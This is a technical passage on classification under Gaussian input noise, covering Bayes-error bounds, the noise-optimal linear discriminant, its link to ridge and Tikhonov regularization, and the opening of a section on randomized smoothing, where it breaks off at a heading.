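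The Bayes error can reach its maximum at a finite noise level. Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 3, with label 1 between 1 and 2 and label 0 elsewhere. Without noise, the Bayes error and the smallest squared error are both zero. Once σ exceeds about 0.8, even a noisy value of 1.5, which favours label 1 the most, is more likely to have come from a point with label 0. The best classifier then always answers 0, and the Bayes error stays at 1/3. The smallest squared error keeps rising towards 2/9 as the predicted probabilities become less informative, so measuring only the misclassification rate would miss the effect of further noise.

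### Bounds from the distance between classes

For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the Bayes error under noise has a closed form. Most data aren't Gaussian, but if the two classes are equally common and the clean input determines the label, the distances between inputs are enough to bound the error from above and below.

For the upper limit, suppose the two classes lie on opposite sides of a slab of width d. A flat boundary through the middle of the slab is at least d/2 from every clean input. Gaussian noise pushes a point at distance r from a flat boundary across it with probability Φ(−r/σ), as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derive in an appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The classifier with this boundary, and hence the Bayes classifier, therefore has an error of at most Φ(−d/(2σ)).

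For the lower bound, let D be the largest distance between two points of opposite classes. Suppose we draw one random input from each class, flip a fair coin to decide which of them gets the noise, and reveal both clean inputs but not the coin's result. The noisy input has the same distribution as in the original problem, and the extra information cannot increase the smallest achievable error. If the clean inputs are a distance r apart, the best rule picks the one nearer to the noisy input. It fails when the noise component toward the other one exceeds r/2, which has probability Φ(−r/(2σ)). Since r is at most D, the Bayes error is at least Φ(−D/(2σ)).

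If each class is a single point, d and D are equal and the error is exactly Φ(−d/(2σ)). For the inputs −1 and +1, the error is Φ(−1/σ), which is 2.3% at σ = 0.5.

The lower limit is often very weak, because D is the largest distance between a point in one class and a point in the other. Suppose one class is spread evenly along a straight wall 100 metres long and the other along a parallel wall 1 metre away. D is about 100 metres, so at σ = 0.5 metres the limit is practically zero. The limit improves if the helper pairs each point with the one directly opposite, which is allowed because it preserves each class's distribution. The points in each pair are then 1 metre apart, so the error is at least Φ(−1) = 15.9%. The slab argument gives the same number as an upper limit, so the smallest achievable error is exactly Φ(−1).

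### Why the length of the noise is misleading

Neither limit depends on the number of dimensions, although the typical length of the noise, σ√dimension, grows without bound as the dimension increases. For the small colour images of the first section, with 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.25, that length is nearly 14. If each class were a single such image and the two images were a distance of 2 apart, the Bayes error would still be only Φ(−4), about 0.003%, because only the noise along the line joining them matters. The other 3,071 components of the noisy input have the same distribution under both labels, so the best classifier ignores them.

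A real classifier has to learn to ignore the noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimension the distributions of noisy and clean images barely overlap, so training only on clean images gives a network no examples like its noisy inputs. It may fail on them even when the noise has hardly raised the Bayes error.

The number of dimensions does matter when the classes differ in many directions. For example, class 0 could remain a single point while class 1 is spread evenly over the sphere of radius 2 around it. All opposite pairs are still exactly 2 apart, but no slab separates the classes, because the sphere surrounds the point. The only useful information is the noisy input's distance from the centre. With σ = 0.25 in 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance averages 192 for class 0 and 196 for class 1, with a standard deviation of about 5 for both. The Bayes error is about 34%,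 up from 0.003%. So even a guaranteed gap between classes is a poor guide to the effect of noise, unless the gap lies along a direction that the classifier can single out.

Extra dimensions help when they come from higher image resolution. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and at 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5 on every pixel. The bird is easy to recognise in the larger picture but not in the smaller one.

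Their appendix gives a precise argument. We call one image the low-resolution version of another if averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels in the larger image produces the smaller one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so adding noise of level 2σ to the larger image and then averaging the blocks gives the smaller image with noise of level σ. Any classifier for small noisy images therefore gives a classifier for large images that performs equally well under twice the noise. Doubling the resolution and the noise level together can't increase the Bayes error, and may reduce it, since the larger image can contain details that averaging removes. Going from 56 to 224 pixels means doubling twice, so the larger images tolerate at least four times the noise.

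Replacing each pixel by a 2 × 2 block of copies also doubles the Euclidean distance between any two images, so d/σ and D/σ stay the same if σ doubles too. Cohen and colleagues use this argument to answer the worry that randomized smoothing might seem less impressive for large images because its certified radius does not depend explicitly on dimension. With twice the noise on the enlarged images, the certified radius doubles, but a perturbation of twice the length, spread over four times as many pixels, changes each pixel by the same amount as before.

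## Two Gaussian classes: a linear discriminant with an added covariance term

Suppose that inputs with label 1 are Gaussian with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ, and inputs with label 0 are Gaussian with mean μ₀ and the same covariance. The noise-optimal predictor and its boundary then have closed forms at every noise level, and the predictor's error rate can be written in terms of the function Φ.

### Deriving the weights

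We start without noise and work with the log-odds of label 1, log(η/(1 − η)), which are positive exactly when label 1 is the better answer. By Bayes' rule they equal the logarithm of p₁/p₀ plus a constant for the priors, ℓ = log(π/(1 − π)). Putting in the two Gaussian densities gives

log-odds(x) = −½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀) + ℓ.

The normalising constants of the densities cancel because both classes have the covariance Σ. When we expand the squares, the terms −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x and +½xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancel too. With m = μ₁ − μ₀ for the difference of the means and c = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 for their midpoint, this leaves

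log-odds(x) = mᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) + ℓ.

This is linear in x with weights Σ⁻¹m, the linear discriminant, so the decision boundary is a hyperplane. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019), a tutorial, derives the same rule and notes that it is Bayes-optimal when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for a trained classifier, in a version of the model where some labels are flipped at random. If fewer than half the labels flip, η moves towards 1/2 but still crosses 1/2 in the same place, so label noise doesn't change the best boundary.

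Input noise does move it. The noisy inputs of class k follow N(μₖ, Σ + σ²I), with the same means and priors as before. Nothing in the derivation depended on which covariance the classes share, so we can replace Σ by Σ + σ²I throughout:

log-odds_σ(x') = w_σᵀ(x' − c) + ℓ, with **w_σ = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m**.

The slope identity from the last section gives the same weights. It equates the gradient of the log-odds at x' to the difference between the average clean inputs given x' under the two labels, divided by σ². For Gaussian classes, the average clean input under label k is μₖ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x' − μₖ). The difference between the two averages is σ²(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m, and dividing by σ² gives w_σ.

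Σ is the covariance within a class. The covariance of all inputs together is Σ + π(1 − π)mmᵀ, which is larger because the class means differ. Mistakenly using it in place of Σ changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction, because the extra term only stretches the covariance along m. The intercept then needs recomputing.

### The two errors

To find the error rate, we need the distribution of the log-odds themselves. Define

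D_σ² = mᵀ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m.

Its square root D_σ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, which is their distance in units of the spread of the classes. Suppose the priors are equal, so that ℓ = 0. For label 1, the noisy input minus the midpoint has mean m/2, so the log-odds have mean w_σᵀm/2 = D_σ²/2 and variance w_σᵀ(Σ + σ²I)w_σ = D_σ². For label 0, the mean is −D_σ²/2 and the variance is the same. The log-odds are therefore N(±D_σ²/2, D_σ²) for any input dimension.

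The classifier is wrong when the log-odds have the wrong sign, which takes a deviation of D_σ/2 standard deviations. So

**Bayes error = Φ(−D_σ/2).**

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give this formula for clean inputs.

The minimum squared error is E[η_σ(1 − η_σ)]. If the log-odds are t, then η_σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and η_σ(1 − η_σ) is the same for t and −t. Both classes therefore contribute equally, and we can average over label 1 alone:

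M = ∫ eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ)² · (2πD_σ²)^(−1/2) exp(−(t − D_σ²/2)²/(2D_σ²)) dt.

This integral has no elementary closed form, but it is one-dimensional and easy to evaluate numerically. Guo and colleagues give an equivalent integral for recovering a label of −1 or +1 from a single noisy number, where the signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to D_σ²/4. We divide their result by 4 because the labels 0 and 1 are half as far apart.

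### A worked example

Take two coordinates with Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and m = (2, 0.4), and equal priors. In the first coordinate the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation within a class is 1. In the second they are only 0.4 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.1. The second coordinate is the better clue on clean data: a classifier that used it alone would be wrong 2.3% of the time, against 15.9% for the first alone. The best rule using both looks like this at four noise levels:

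| σ | Weights w_σ | D_σ² | Bayes error | Minimum squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 40) | 20 | 1.3% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | (1.98, 20) | 11.96 | 4.2% | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | (1.6, 1.54) | 3.82 | 16.4% | 0.116 |
| 1 | (1, 0.40) | 2.16 | 23.1% | 0.158 |

Noise of σ = 0.5 multiplies the error by 13, even though it is small compared with the distance between the means (about 2.04), because it obscures the difference between the classes in the second coordinate. On noisy inputs, a classifier using only that coordinate would be wrong 34.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for one using only the first.

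The weights have to change with the noise, and using the wrong ones is expensive. Any linear rule whose boundary passes through the midpoint c and whose weights w satisfy wᵀm > 0 has the error Φ(−wᵀm / (2√(wᵀCw))), where C is the within-class covariance of the inputs it is tested on. For three such rules, this gives:

| Rule | Weights | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
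| Clean-optimal | (2, 40) | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| Noise-optimal for σ = 0.5 | (1.6, 1.54) | 11.8% | 16.4% |
| Nearest class mean | (2, 0.4) | 14.9% | 17.7% |

The clean-optimal rule does badly on noisy inputs because it multiplies the second coordinate by 40. On clean inputs, the log-odds average +10 for one class and −10 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 within each class. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the second coordinate adds an error with a standard deviation of 20 to the log-odds. Even the crude rule of picking the nearest class mean does far better on these noisy inputs.

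Conversely, a classifier trained on noisy inputs has an error of 11.8% on clean inputs, where 1.3% was possible. But its boundary is further from the data, which matters for the certified radius. The mean of each class is 0.86 from the noise-optimal boundary and 0.25 from the clean-optimal one.

### Reading the weights in the eigenbasis

The example has a diagonal Σ, but the same reading works for any covariance if we take coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ. Noise only adds σ² to each eigenvalue λᵢ, so with mᵢ for the component of m along the i-th eigenvector,

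(w_σ)ᵢ = mᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²) and D_σ² = Σᵢ mᵢ²/(λᵢ + σ²).

Each direction contributes its own term to D_σ², and that term falls to half its clean value when σ² = λᵢ, that is, when the noise has the same standard deviation as the data in that direction. Directions of low variance therefore lose their influence first. At σ = 0.1 in the example, the second coordinate's contribution has dropped from 16 to 8, while the first's has only gone from 4 to 3.96. At σ = 0.5 the contributions are 0.62 and 3.2. (Ridge regression, which adds a constant to the same eigenvalues, has the same effect on the weights.)

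When σ² is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the denominators are close to σ², so w_σ is close to m/σ². The rule then approaches the nearest-class-mean rule, whose boundary is perpendicular to m. In the example, the angle between the weights and m is 75.8° without noise, 73.0° at σ = 0.1, 32.6° at σ = 0.5 and 10.3° at σ = 1. For any Σ and m, this angle never increases as the noise grows. To prove this, differentiate the cosine of the angle with respect to σ² and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

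Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this angle to measure how vulnerable a linear classifier is to small adversarial perturbations. They point out that a boundary can tilt a long way along a low-variance direction with little effect on how it classifies the data. For example, with variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs. They also found that a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) returned to the nearest-class-mean direction under very strong regularisation.

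They distinguish tilts that improve accuracy from tilts that come only from overfitting. The tilt in our example improves accuracy, since the error on clean inputs would rise to 14.9% without it. Added noise removes both kinds, because the formula for w_σ shrinks the weight along a low-variance direction regardless of how informative that direction is.

If some λᵢ is 0 and mᵢ is not, the clean classes don't overlap, the Bayes error is 0 and Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) handles a singular Σ by replacing the inverse with the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions of zero variance. That is correct in the paper's setting, where the difference between the means has no component along those directions. With noise, the covariance Σ + σ²I is always invertible, because all its eigenvalues are at least σ². Past a certain noise level, the clean variance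 of the fine detail hardly affects the error. If we set the second variance in the example to 0 instead of 0.01, the clean error drops from 1.3% to 0, but the error at σ = 0.5 is still 16.4%.

### Averaging η instead of smoothing the inputs

The noise-averaged predictor behaves quite differently on the same classes. Let t be the clean log-odds at some point x, and let w = Σ⁻¹m be the clean weights. Adding noise σZ to x changes the log-odds by σwᵀZ, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The average of η around x is therefore

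(η * φ_σ)(x) = E[s(t + σ‖w‖Z₁)], with s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and Z₁ a single standard Gaussian.

This average has no closed form, but we can locate the boundary by symmetry. Since s(−u) = 1 − s(u), the values at Z₁ and −Z₁ add up to 1 when t = 0, so the average there is 1/2. The average rises with t because s does. The averaged predictor is therefore above 1/2 exactly where the clean one is, so **the boundary doesn't move**, whatever the values of σ, Σ and the priors, although the probabilities become less extreme.

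The same holds if we average decisions instead of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier by majority vote leaves it unchanged at every noise level, because Gaussian noise centred at x puts more than half its mass on the same side of a flat boundary as x.

Suppose a noisy input in the example is (0.5, −0.2), measured from the midpoint, with σ = 0.5. The clean log-odds there are 1 − 8 = −7, so η gives label 1 a probability of 0.001. The noise-averaged predictor raises this to 0.36 but still predicts 0. The noise-optimal log-odds are 0.8 − 0.31 = 0.49, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.62, so the optimal prediction is 1. An exact value of −0.2 in the second coordinate would be strong evidence for label 0, but with this much noise it is weak evidence, and the first coordinate outweighs it.

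Across all noisy inputs, the averaged predictor makes the same decisions as the clean rule, so its error rate is 31.3%, compared with 16.4% for the noise-optimal rule. The σ²I term comes from smoothing each class's input density with the noise, not from averaging the function η over the same noise.

This example also shows how much the mistake in Pal and Sulam's appendix, which equates the two predictors, can matter. They study training on noisy inputs, smoothing the result and then testing on clean inputs. If ideal noise training produced the noise-averaged predictor, its decisions on Gaussian classes would be the clean-optimal ones, smoothing would leave them unchanged, and the procedure would lose no accuracy at any noise level. In the example, with σ = 0.5 in training, the procedure actually raises the clean error from 1.3% to 11.8%. Their theorems assume bounded inputs and Gaussian inputs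 are unbounded, but cutting off the far tails would barely change these numbers.

### When the direction never changes

If Σ = λI, so that the classes are equally spread in all directions, then w_σ = m/(λ + σ²). The weight vector gets shorter as σ grows but always points along m. With equal priors, the boundary is the same at every noise level, so a classifier trained on clean data is already optimal on noisy data. Its error still rises, to Φ(−‖m‖/(2√(λ + σ²))).

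The probabilities do need correcting, however. With λ = 1, σ = 1 and ‖m‖ = 2, the clean predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.88 at the mean of class 1, the noise-averaged predictor gives 0.78, and the correct probability given a noisy input is 0.73. The three predictors therefore have the same error rate here but different squared errors.

More generally, the direction stays fixed whenever m is an eigenvector of Σ. This is also the condition under which the rule "answer by the sign of mᵀ(x − c)" is optimal on clean data. Dan and colleagues give that rule, written sign(μᵀx), as the Bayes classifier for a general covariance. In our example it would be the nearest-class-mean rule, with an error of 14.9% instead of 1.3%. Their formula looks like an oversight, since the paper's theorem on classification against an adversary gives Σ⁻¹μ when the allowed perturbation is zero.

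### Unequal priors

With unequal priors, ℓ = log(π/(1 − π)) is no longer 0, and the boundary shifts from the midpoint towards the mean of the rarer class. The distance it shifts is |ℓ|/‖w_σ‖. Noise shortens w_σ and leaves ℓ alone, so the shift grows with the noise. The error is

π Φ(−D_σ/2 − ℓ/D_σ) + (1 − π) Φ(−D_σ/2 + ℓ/D_σ),

which Dobriban and colleagues state for classes with equal spread in all directions. The general case follows by rescaling the coordinates so that Σ + σ²I becomes the identity.

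Suppose only 20% of the cases in the example have label 1, so that ℓ = −1.39. On clean inputs the boundary shifts by 0.03 and the Bayes error is 1.0%. At σ = 0.5 the shift is 0.62 and the error is 11.6%. At σ = 1 the shift is 1.29 and the error is 15.4%. The boundary has then passed the mean of class 1, so an input at that mean gets the label 0, and the best classifier mislabels 58% of the cases with label 1. The boundary passes the mean of class 1 when D_σ² falls below 2|ℓ|.

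For very large σ, the shift is about |ℓ|σ²/‖m‖, while the spread of the inputs grows only in proportion to σ. Nearly all noisy inputs then fall on the same side of the boundary, and the error approaches 20%, the share of the rarer class.

### Unequal covariances

If the classes have different covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, the terms that are quadratic in x no longer cancel. *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (2024) writes the optimal rule as the sum of a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. Noise turns Σₖ into Σₖ + σ²I, and with Aₖ = (Σₖ + σ²I)⁻¹ the quadratic part has the coefficient matrix

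½(A₀ − A₁) = ½A₀(Σ₁ − Σ₀)A₁.

For large σ, both A₀ and A₁ are close to I/σ², so this matrix is close to (Σ₁ − Σ₀)/(2σ⁴). If the origin is at the midpoint of the means, the linear coefficient A₁μ₁ − A₀μ₀ is close to m/σ². So the quadratic coefficient decays as 1/σ⁴ and the linear one as 1/σ².

The noise also makes the inputs larger. A noisy coordinate has a typical size of σ, so the quadratic part of the log-odds falls roughly as 1/σ² and the linear part as 1/σ. The curvature still disappears, but more slowly than the quadratic coefficients shrink.

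Suppose the input has one coordinate, class 0 has mean 0 and variance 1, class 1 has mean 2 and variance 4, and the priors are equal. On clean inputs, the optimal rule assigns class 1 to values above 1.24 and also to values below −2.57, because very low values are more likely under the wider class. Adding noise with σ = 3 raises the variances to 10 and 13, which are proportionally much closer. The upper boundary moves to 1.65 and the lower one to about −15, which is more than four standard deviations below both means, so for practical purposes the rule has a single threshold.

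But noise doesn't make every such problem linear. If the two means coincide, m is 0 and only the difference in covariance carries information about the label, at any noise level. The point surrounded by a sphere in the last section is similar, though the sphere isn't Gaussian, and a flat boundary would do hardly better than guessing there. The difference in covariance can also remain important when the means differ slightly and there are many coordinates, because many small differences in variance add up.

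## Input noise and ridge regularization

Ridge regression also gives the weights (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m, without adding noise to the inputs. It fits a linear predictor by least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights. Adding input noise is equivalent to adding this penalty for linear predictors, but only approximately so for neural networks.

### Linear predictors: an exact match

Let f(x) = wᵀx + b. On a noisy input the output is f(X) + σwᵀZ. The second part has mean 0 and variance σ²‖w‖², and it is independent of X and Y, so

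**E[(f(X_σ) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − Y)²] + σ²‖w‖².**

The right side is the ridge objective with λ = σ². This holds at every noise level and for any distribution of inputs and labels. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves the same identity for linear denoisers, where the target is the clean input, and notes that correlated noise or noise with unequal variances gives a weighted penalty instead. If the noise has covariance K, the penalty is wᵀKw.

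To get the minimizing weights, code two equally common classes as −1 and +1. The covariance of all inputs together is then Σ + mmᵀ/4, and the covariance between input and label is m/2. With A = Σ + σ²I and u = m/2, the best weights solve (A + uuᵀ)w = u. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after adding a term of the form uuᵀ:

(A + uuᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uuᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + uᵀA⁻¹u).

Multiplying by u leaves

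w = A⁻¹u / (1 + uᵀA⁻¹u) = 2/(4 + D_σ²) · (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m.

The best intercept is −wᵀc, so ridge regression gives the same boundary as the noise-optimal discriminant. The derivation uses only the class means and the within-class covariance. We need Gaussian classes only to conclude that no other boundary, linear or not, does better.

However, the ridge predictor's outputs are poor probabilities. In the two-coordinate example of the last section, the ridge weights at σ = 0.5 are (0.41, 0.39), about a quarter of the log-odds weights (1.6, 1.54). With labels converted to 0/1, the ridge predictor's squared error is 1/(4 + D_σ²), or 0.128, compared with 0.116 for the noise-optimal predictor. The gap is wider on clean inputs, where the errors are 0.042 and 0.010.

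### Bishop's expansion for nonlinear models

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the idea to any smooth predictor f, such as a neural network. (Tikhonov regularization penalizes the squared derivatives of a function.) For small σ,

f(x + σZ) ≈ f(x) + σZᵀ∇f(x) + ½σ²ZᵀH(x)Z,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Putting this into the squared loss and averaging over Z gives

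E[(f(X_σ) − Y)²] ≈ E[(f(X) − Y)²] + σ²E‖∇f(X)‖² + σ²E[(f(X) − Y)Δf(X)].

The last term takes a lot of computation to evaluate and can be arbitrarily negative, because f can bend sharply upwards wherever its prediction is too low. To justify dropping it, Bishop averages over Y at each x, which replaces Y with η(X). The minimizing f differs from η only by an amount of order σ², so the term is of order σ⁴. Dropping it leaves the penalty σ²E‖∇f(X)‖². (Bishop mistakenly prints the dropped term with an extra factor of ½, but this doesn't affect the argument.) For a linear f, the gradient is w everywhere, so the penalty is again the ridge penalty.

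As input noise increases from zero, the minimum of the penalized loss initially grows at the same rate as the exact minimum squared error. The exact rate holds at every noise level, but Bishop's penalty is accurate only near zero noise.

### The same loss but a different minimizer

Bishop also states that the loss with the last term and the loss without it have the same minimizing function. This is true only in the sense that both minimizers approach η as σ goes to 0. The dropped term is zero at f = η, but its slope there isn't zero, and the slope determines which way the minimum moves. Working out both minimizers to order σ² gives

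- noise training: η + σ²(½Δη + ∇log p · ∇η)
- gradient penalty: η + σ²(Δη + ∇log p · ∇η).

The best predictor from noisy inputs and the function that minimizes the penalized loss agree when η is linear. Otherwise they differ by as much as the correction to η. Suppose X is standard Gaussian, Y = X² and σ = 0.1. At an input of 0, the best predictor from noisy inputs gives 0.0099 and the penalized minimizer gives 0.0196. The minimum losses are almost the same, 0.0394 with noisy inputs and 0.0392 with the penalty.

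An exact identity explains the discrepancy. Let F = f * φ_σ be the average of f over noise. For a fixed clean input, the expected squared loss is the squared loss of the average output plus the variance of the output, so

E[(f(X_σ) − Y)²] = E[(F(X) − Y)²] + E[Var(f(X + σZ) | X)].

For small σ, the variance is about σ²‖∇F‖², so the noise acts as a squared-gradient penalty on the averaged function F rather than on f, which is less smooth. In the example, averaging the noise-optimal predictor over the noise gives 0.0197 at 0, very close to the penalized solution.

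A finite training set adds a further problem, because it usually has only one label for each x and so nothing to average over. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, warn that if the predictions are too high or too low on average, the second-derivative term may reward strong curvature. Their experiments nevertheless show little difference between input noise and an explicit gradient penalty. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.82% for a plain network, 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty. On a second set of digits, noise and penalty both reached 4.85%, against 5.74% for the plain network. Combining the two lowered the error to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on the second set.

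### Other losses and larger noise

Most classifiers minimize the log loss (cross-entropy) instead of the squared error. Bishop's argument then gives the penalty

½σ²E[‖∇f(X)‖² / (f(X)(1 − f(X)))].

In logistic regression, where the log-odds are linear with weights w, the input-noise penalty becomes ½σ²‖w‖²E[f(1 − f)]. Inputs that the model classifies with near certainty contribute almost nothing to the expectation, so this isn't a ridge penalty.

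That is also where the small-noise formula can fail badly. In the two-coordinate example, the clean-optimal weights are (2, 40), and the log-odds at the mean of class 1 are 10. For an input at that mean, the formula gives an increase in log loss of 0.009 at σ = 0.5. The true increase is about 4, because the noise often makes the model confidently wrong. Training on noisy data avoids this error. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the noise-optimal log-odds are linear, so logistic regression on enough noisy data finds (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹m at any σ, with the right length and direction.

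Two 2026 papers illustrate the limits of the expansion in large models. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) adapts an image-generating model to find artifacts in tissue images, and adds noise to the model's conditioning input during training. The penalty coefficient grows 64-fold over an eightfold range of noise levels, but the measured benefit stays flat. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) adds recorded artifacts to brain signals. It shows that this reduces to a gradient penalty, weighted towards the directions in which the artifacts vary most, if the decoder is locally linear in those directions or the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The second condition is Bishop's argument, which justifies using the penalty to approximate the value of the loss near the optimum. The Y = X² example shows that it doesn't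 justify using the penalty to locate the optimum.

Input noise and a penalty can also affect training differently. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses the gradient of the first-layer weights in two-layer networks. Two components usually dominate this gradient, one tied to the model's current errors and the other to the direction in which the data vary most. Input noise can strengthen the first component, and a gradient penalty can strengthen the second.

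### The same formula for want of data

Statisticians were adding a multiple of I to the covariance matrix for a different reason. In practice Σ is unknown, and its estimate Σ̂ from a small sample systematically overestimates the large eigenvalues and underestimates the small ones. The discriminant divides by the eigenvalues, so it gives far too much weight to directions that only appear to have low variance. With more dimensions than examples, some estimated eigenvalues are zero and Σ̂⁻¹ doesn't exist.

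Friedman (1988; journal version 1989), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, replaces Σ̂ by (1 − γ)Σ̂ + γtI, where t is the average eigenvalue and γ is between 0 and 1. A second parameter controls how far the classes share one covariance. Friedman chooses both parameters by cross-validation, which tests each setting on examples left out of the fit. With a shared covariance, the weights are proportional to (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹m̂, where λ = γt/(1 − γ) and m̂ is the estimated difference of the means. Ramey, Stein and colleagues (2016), in *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, describe adding λI directly to Σ̂ as a common form of the method.

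Friedman tested it on three Gaussian classes with 40 training examples in total. The classes shared a covariance whose largest eigenvalue was 100 times the smallest. The average error rates over 100 repetitions were:

| Dimensions | Means differ mostly in low-variance directions: linear discriminant | Regularized | Means differ mostly in high-variance directions: linear discriminant | Regularized |
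|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 6% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 20 | 24% | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| 40 | 59% | 39% | 58% | 18% |

Regularization helps most when the low-variance directions contain little information about the class, because it reduces their influence on the classifier. When those directions contain most of the information, regularization slightly hurts performance unless the data are so scarce that the unregularized method fails.

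Ridge regularization adds λI to compensate for a poor estimate of Σ, so the best λ goes to zero as the sample grows. Friedman notes that with large samples regularization usually helps little and sometimes hurts slightly. The σ²I from input noise remains however much data there is, because it is part of the true covariance of the inputs. If Σ is known exactly, adding σ²I is the right correction for noisy inputs. It cannot reduce the error on clean inputs, and it increases that error in the two-coordinate example.

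In ridge regularization, Friedman says there is nothing special about shrinking towards the identity matrix I, and that rescaling the measurements, say from metres to centimetres, changes the result. With input noise, I comes from the covariance of the noise. If one sensor is noisier than another, its diagonal entry must be larger, and a change of units changes the noise covariance along with Σ.

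If the training inputs already contain the sensor's noise, their sample covariance estimates Σ + σ²I, so adding σ²I counts the noise twice. The correction is needed when the training inputs are clean and future inputs will be noisy.

### How many noisy copies it takes

The ridge identity averages over all possible noise, but a program can draw only a finite number of noise vectors. Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000), in *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training*, show that training a linear discriminant on noisy copies adds the sample covariance of the noise vectors to Σ̂. This covariance approaches σ²I only as the number of copies grows. With few copies, it is a random matrix that can make the classifier worse. In high dimensions, its eigenvalues still range from about 0.25σ² to 2.25σ² when there are four times as many noise vectors as dimensions.

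It helps to draw new noise at every training step. Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, studies linear regression on the original data plus K noisy copies. With fresh noise at each step, the expected update is that of ridge regression with λ = σ²K/(K + 1), where the factor K/(K + 1) appears because one of the K + 1 copies has no noise. In simulations with 20 examples, the training curves matched those of ridge regression with both 15 and 100 input variables. When Hagiwara fixed the noise before training, the curves no longer matched late in training, and with 100 variables the model overfitted that noise.

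Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, give a sharper account for a nonlinear model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. As the number ℓ of noisy copies per example goes to infinity, training with noise becomes equivalent to training on clean inputs with a weighted ridge penalty and a different activation function. Averaging the original activation function over the noise gives a function that meets their conditions for the new one, so their result matches the split above into an averaged function F and a penalty for the variance around it.

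In Dhifallah and Lu's simulations, 70 to 180 noisy copies of each training example were enough to get very close to the limit of infinitely many copies. With fewer copies, the test error peaks where the model has just enough features to fit all its training data. Training on ℓ noisy copies of each of the n clean examples moves this peak from n features to ℓn features. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs and rests on a conjecture that Dhifallah and Lu support by simulation but don't prove in general.

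### Noise that follows the data

Real data often lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension than the input space, so most isotropic noise points away from the surface. Skurichina and colleagues tried noise that moves each training point only along the lines to its nearest neighbours in the same class. They trained small networks with three hidden units on four artificial data sets, choosing the best noise level for each kind of noise. The directed noise gave lower error than isotropic noise when the training set was small and the data lay near a two-dimensional surface, but not when the data filled more dimensions. Varying the number of neighbours from two to five made little difference. The advantage largely disappeared with many noisy copies, so part of the gain comes from needing fewer copies.

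Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, show that small noise along the surface penalizes only the part of the gradient that lies along it. They drop the second-derivative term by assuming that the model fits every training label exactly. They fitted networks to functions on six surfaces in three dimensions, mostly from 200 training points, and compared the squared error with that of a network trained without noise. On the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, isotropic noise made no difference, noise in the tangent plane cut the error to 0.62 of the baseline, and noise that moved points along the sheet itself cut it to 0.46 or 0.47. On the other five surfaces, the differences were within the error bars of the five runs. The Swiss roll is hard for isotropic noise because the noise can carry a point across the gap to a neighbouring layer, where the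 function has a different value.

Directed noise is a better regularizer in such cases, but training with isotropic noise works better if the real noise is isotropic. If we train the two-coordinate example with noise of σ = 0.5 in the high-variance coordinate only, the weights become (1.6, 40) and the clean error stays at 1.3%. When the test inputs have noise in both coordinates, the error is 32%, about twice the 16.4% we get by training on isotropic noise.

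## Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class c with the largest vote share p_c(x) = P(f(x + σZ) = c), where f is any base classifier, even a large neural network.

In randomized smoothing, the noise is part of the prediction method, and x itself may be clean. Suppose class A wins the vote over noisy copies of x with share p_A, and the runner-up B gets p_B. An adversary who replaces x by x + δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the shares can't change much. Certifying a radius means proving how short δ must be to guarantee that A still wins.

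### Three bounds for the same vote

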